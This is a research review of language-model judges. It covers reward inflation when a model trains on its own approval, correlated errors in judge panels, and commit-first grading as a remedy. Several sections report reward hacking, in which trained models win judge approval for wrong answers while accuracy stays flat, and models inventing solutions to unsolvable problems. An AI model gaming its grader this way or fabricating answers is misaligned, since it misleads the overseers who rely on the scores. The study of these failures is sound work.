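When a model invented a solution to an unsolvable problem instead of stating that there was none, the verbalization probe's output changed more than the knowledge probe's. Strong hints that a problem might be unsolvable had a similar effect, changing only the verbalization probe's prediction on 27% to 55% of the unsolvable problems, depending on the model, and only the knowledge probe's on 8% to 13%. Xiros and colleagues attribute invented solutions mainly to what models express, even when the models internally represent the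 problem as unsolvable.

Some of this difference may come from the probes' training. A hint doesn't change whether a problem is solvable, so training the knowledge probe across several prompts made it insensitive to hints. The verbalization probe was trained to predict responses, which do change with hints. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about solvability, and the probe could recover little of it from the weakest model, where its AUROC was 0.66.

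The experiment tested models that were solving problems, so it can't show whether a judge has the same hidden information when it grades someone else's solution. If the judge does, its stated confidence could be high even though its activations indicate that the question is flawed.

Few studies, if any, have measured judges' confidence in answers to such questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes questions with false premises, missing context and unknown answers, but its judge only detects whether a model declined to answer them. A separate judge grades correctness, and only on answerable questions that have a reference answer. A direct test would give a judge both an invented answer and a reply that identifies the flaw in the question, and record the judge's confidence in each. It could also include sound questions with replies that wrongly call them unanswerable, to catch judges that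 reward caution regardless of the question, as the judge of the second-floor reply may have done.

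## What happens when the judge's approval is the reward, and when it must answer first

A judge's leniency towards plausible answers matters more when its approval is a training reward. Each mistake it accepts makes the model being trained more likely to repeat similar ones, so errors that the judge misses can become more common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), C. Zhou measured how large this effect can become and tested a remedy in which the judge must settle on its own answer before using the candidate answer.

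### Training a model on its own approval

C. Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. The model graded its own answers without seeing reference answers, and training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted on 1,319 other problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were right had stayed near 0.20.

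The gap between the two shares depends on the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers the judge accepts, and w its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

pass rate = at + (1 − a)w

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)w − a(1 − t).

The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts every answer (w = 1 and t = 1). With an accuracy of 0.20, the largest possible gap is 0.80, and the actual gap was 0.74. By the end of training, the judge accepted right answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which implies that it accepted about 99% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones.

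An accuracy of 20% is far below what Qwen3-4B can do. C. Zhou had it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off, but with reasoning the same model solves 93% of these problems. At 93% accuracy, the gap couldn't have exceeded 7 points. The 74-point gap therefore shows what can happen when a model answers problems it mostly gets wrong, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training on school maths. C. Zhou argues that the real danger is for models working near the limit of their ability. Developers also most want to train models on problems near that limit.

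In a control where the reward came from the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the inflation didn't appear, so the training method alone didn't cause it. C. Zhou also ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both the model being trained and the judge. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, but in the other two it didn't rise. Inflation therefore seems to be common with this kind of training, but not certain.

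The more accurate a model is, the less the judge's average reward can exceed its true accuracy. The model that Agnihotri and Kapoor trained started at 72% on a standard maths test, and the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. In their run on problems that the model mostly failed, the reward could have exceeded accuracy by as much as 0.83, but the judge accepted only 9% to 10% of the wrong answers throughout. A large gap requires a judge that accepts wrong answers as well as a model that gives many of them. The judge was much larger than the model in training, and the run on hard problems lasted only 50 steps, so a weaker judge or a longer run might have ended differently.

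Changing how the judge sees the answers doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes two attempts. In one, the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, on the theory that a right solution would expose a wrong one, but hacking set in faster than with single grading. In the other, the model broke its solution into small steps for the judge to check in turn, but accuracy peaked at a lower level and later fell faster.

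### Why adding judges helped so little

The model seems to have learned more than the quirks of one judge. C. Zhou gave its answers to judges that had played no part in the training, and they also accepted most of the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, and Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%. A Qwen model 3.5 times as large as the original judge accepted 77%. Even when Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed in the run that C. Zhou examined most closely, and 65% on average over three runs.

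The usual explanation is that the judges share mistakes, but simple multiplication accounts for most of the 55%. If the three judges had erred independently, the share of wrong answers accepted by all of them would have been the product of their separate rates, roughly

0.90 × 0.57 × 0.92 = 0.47.

Even if these three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have approved nearly half of the wrong answers. Shared mistakes added another 8 percentage points, and the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone.

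Shared mistakes made a bigger difference on programs written by a model that hadn't trained on a judge's approval. Three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, compared with about 7% if they had erred independently. When the three judges' joint approval was the reward on GSM8K, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which hadn't contributed to the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

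Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of three datasets, mostly by deciding whether one sentence follows from the other. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. For k judges with an average correlation of φ,

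effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset, the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member, and with a simulation in which judges of the same ability voted independently. RewardBench, the fourth dataset, contains pairs of chatbot answers.

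| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Reasoning step by step made the judges' errors more alike, raising φ to 0.456.

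People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. A developer also needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best. Kohli's formula measures how redundant the judges are, and a panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to 21 judge configurations on an online-shopping task and finds only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than every individual judge.

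Redundancy between judges matters most when a developer relies on a second judge to catch the first one's confident mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) took the errors about which JEV was most confident and gave the same items to three language-model judges. The language models repeated JEV's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time; if their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%. Some of these may not be real errors, because most of the judges rated answers lower than the human raters did, perhaps because of conventions the models had not been told about. Still, one judge's high confidence and another's agreement are not two separate pieces of evidence.

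### Making the judge answer first

Commit-first judging changes what the judge has to do before it can approve an answer:

1. The judge reads the question and works out an answer.
2. It writes that answer in a form a program can read, and can't change it afterwards.
3. The program compares the answer with the candidate's, and accepts the candidate only if they match.

The strictest version, often called blind solving, never shows the judge the candidate answer. C. Zhou also tested a version that showed the judge the candidate answer but required it to write its own before comparing answers.

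A commit-first judge could approve the combinatorics solution that counts some arrangements twice only if its own attempt produced the same wrong number.

On a sample of 128 GSM8K problems, C. Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the candidate answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write its own answer first, this false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the whole sample. With blind solving, the rate was about the same on all 1,319 problems, and the judge accepted 97% of the right answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much, with a false-positive rate of 3.5% when it wrote its own answer first.

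The low rate follows from the matching rule. If the judge accepts a wrong candidate, its own answer must be the same wrong answer. It can therefore accept wrong candidates no more often than it gets those questions wrong itself:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy.

For a judge that solves 93% of the problems, the ceiling is 0.07. The actual rate was lower because two wrong numbers seldom coincide.

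The solve accuracy in this formula must be measured on the questions the candidates got wrong, which are usually harder. Suppose a judge solves 93 problems out of 100 and the model in training solves 90. If the judge's seven failures all fall among the model's ten, and their wrong answers match, the judge will accept seven of the ten wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 70%. C. Zhou's result doesn't have this weakness, because the candidates were wrong on about 80% of the problems. A judge that failed only 7% of all the problems must have solved at least 91% of those.

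The bound also assumes that the candidate doesn't influence the judge's answer. Blind solving guarantees this, but a judge that can see the candidate might copy it. That evidently happened very little in the version where the judge saw the candidate.

The method also worked as a reward. C. Zhou repeated the training with blind solving in place of ordinary grading, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the samples checked. With ordinary grading, the false-positive rate on the same problems had risen from 0.65 to 0.89. Accuracy stayed about the same under both rewards, so blind solving prevented the rise in false positives but didn't make the model better at maths.

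### Commitment or room to reason

C. Zhou's explanation for the difference is anchoring, the pull of a displayed candidate on the judge's own view of the right answer. A judge that relied on an independent answer couldn't have a false-positive rate above 0.07, so C. Zhou takes the excess, 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, as proof that the candidate influenced it. A standard inequality converts this into a minimum amount of information that the judge's answer must have taken from the candidate:

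2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits.

But this calculation treats every approval as if the judge had adopted the candidate's answer. A judge that never worked out an answer, and approved candidates because they looked plausible, would exceed the ceiling just as easily, even though it had no answer of its own for a candidate to pull it away from.

The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the two kinds of judge had unequal space to reason. With Gemma, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problems had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. The ordinary prompt also required the score before the explanation, so reasoning in the explanation couldn't affect the score.

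In the main comparison on GSM8K, the judge's own answers were right 97% of the time when it committed to an answer before judging. The same model was right only about 20% of the time with its reasoning switched off, so it almost certainly reasoned at some length before committing. The fall from 0.719 to 0.012 therefore reflects both committing to an answer and having room to work one out. On programming problems, the token budgets were closer, at 12,288 for judging and 24,576 for solving, and committing first removed only part of the false approval. But programming was also harder for these judges, so the smaller effect may have nothing to do with the budgets.

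A judge's reasoning seems to matter in its own right. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on the approval of judges that don't reason led to severe reward hacking. Models trained with small reasoning judges also earned nearly the highest possible rewards, but an outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave them increasingly high scores. Since the outside judge is also a language model, it may have the same blind spots, as C. Zhou's other judges did.

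Committing to an answer probably helps as well. The judges that Lin and colleagues tested already reasoned step by step, yet their verdicts followed their own answers much more closely once they had those answers as a reference. A direct test would give all judges the same token budget and freedom to reason, and vary only whether they must commit to an answer first.

A strong enough judge may not need to answer the question first. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each maths problem four times, then asked a checker which of the different answers was sound. When the small models checked their own answers, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a majority vote. When gpt-oss-120b checked them with the same prompt, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with the vote. The strong checker accepted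 at most 5.2% of the wrong answers, although it never had to write an answer of its own.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how reliable a checker must be before its verdict should overrule a vote. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. A checker's approval therefore has to be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one to justify choosing the single-vote answer. The measured ratio was 1.6 for the small models and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b. In one case, a small model copied a rule that payment starts after the first four lawn mowings, then approved a calculation that included payment for every mowing.

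It is less clear how the strong checker reached its verdicts. As a reasoning model, it may have solved each problem first, and it also had rival answers to compare. Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how often it could solve the original problems by itself.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Commit-first judging should fail when the judge can't answer the question. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for each task in batches of eight, with the best-scoring programs serving as examples for the next batch. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, given a prompt from a widely used evaluation package. Gozel counted a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. Each task had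 two runs, which differed only by chance.

| Task | Wrongly approved, ordinary judging | Wrongly approved, commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge approved programs that joined non-touching intervals, such as 1–2 and 3–4. It correctly described what the responsible line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Its error was in interpreting the task, so reading the program more carefully wouldn't have helped. When the judge had to write its own program first, that program was correct and the false approvals disappeared.

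On the duration task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed input and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. With ordinary judging, both runs had ended with fully correct programs despite the false approvals. With commit-first judging, one run ended at 96% on the hidden tests. The other ended at 67%, the same as the judge's own program, with an evaluation score of 0.99.

The other two tasks showed no false approval, because Sonnet's programs for them were correct from the start. This fits C. Zhou's ceiling of one minus accuracy, which is zero when every answer is right.

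Four tasks with two runs each are enough to demonstrate a failure but not to estimate how common it is. Gozel had set a rule in advance for choosing tasks that would have excluded all four, but reports them anyway and calls the rule a design error. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in finding faults in them, but has published the test suites and the record of every run.

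A larger experiment by C. Zhou found the same dependence on the judge's ability. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best. The table shows the rate at which the judge approved its picks minus the rate at which those picks passed the hidden tests.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
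| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

Having to answer first made the 1.7B judge worse. Most of its own answers were wrong, and because the same model had written the candidate answers, it was likely to repeat their mistakes.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition directly in six small models that answer questions about medical images. When a model retried a question it had answered wrongly, without seeing its first answer, it made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time. When the same models graded answers in the ordinary way, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Commit-first judging would probably have been no stricter, because hiding the candidate answer doesn't help a model that misreads the image the same way both times.

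When the judge must answer first and gets the answer wrong, rewarding agreement with it can do more harm than using a lenient judge. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem. Two are right, three repeat the judge's mistake, and three are wrong in other ways. Only the three that match the judge's answer score 1, and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.375. After GRPO subtracts that average, each right answer gets a credit of −0.375 and each answer that repeats the judge's mistake gets 0.625, so training makes the right answers less likely. If no answer had repeated the judge's mistake, all eight would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The danger is therefore greatest when the judge and the model in training are the same or closely related.

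Gozel suggests checking in advance whether the judge can do the task. Each judge tried every task three times, and Gozel scored the attempts against the hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither judge solved the duration task. The cheaper judge can evidently be the better one for a particular task, since Haiku solved the interval task all three times and Opus only once. With ordinary judging, Haiku also wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs on that task, compared with at least 90 for Opus.

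Gozel concludes that the probe predicts where commit-first judging is safe, but the evidence is thin. Opus solved the interval task only once in three tries, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly there in both runs. The judge commits to one program for a whole run, and the one Gozel recorded happened to be correct. If the true success rate is one in three, most runs would start from a wrong program. Three attempts are also too few to tell a judge that usually succeeds from one that usually fails.

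The probe still measures the right thing. When the judge must commit to its own answer first, the plausibility score, f, drops out of the toy model. A right answer then scores only if the judge solves the question, and a wrong one only if the judge makes the same mistake. The score depends more on the judge's competence than before, but this dependence is explicit, and a developer can estimate that competence from questions with known answers.

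Such a score is still not the probability that an answer is correct. If a judge solves a problem once in ten tries, it will reject a correct answer nine times out of ten, so a rejection may mean only that the problem is too hard for the judge.

Developers don't appear to make judges answer first very often. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation packages and found 24 where committing to an answer first would make sense, but none required it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the candidate answer already in view, much like the instruction that left the false-positive rate at 0.719 in C. Zhou's study.

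### Answers that cannot be matched

Commit-first judging needs a final answer that software can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. Two correct programs can look different, so even in Gozel's experiment the comparison was less exact than in C. Zhou's. Proofs, summaries and advice are still harder to compare, because a good answer may have little in common with the one the judge would have written.

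An answer the judge commits to first works like a reference answer, and references can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, more of the judge's complaints were about real errors when it had the original article, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A judge that wrote its own summary first and compared others with it could have the same problem.

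Having a judge commit in advance to something other than an answer hasn't worked well so far. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence from two open-ended answers and then choose between them using only that evidence. Agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 points lower than when the judges did both in one step, and the order of the answers affected the verdict more often. But these judges could no longer see the answers when they decided, so the result isn't evidence against having a judge commit to criteria while keeping the answers in view. C. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to grading criteria or runnable tests when there is no single answer to match.

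Accepting only answers that match the judge's own also ignores what the judge could learn by checking the candidate's argument. Checking may be easier than solving the problem, as it was for the models in *Hard2Verify*. A judge that can find a flaw in a proof it couldn't have written is useful on the very problems where its own answer is unreliable.
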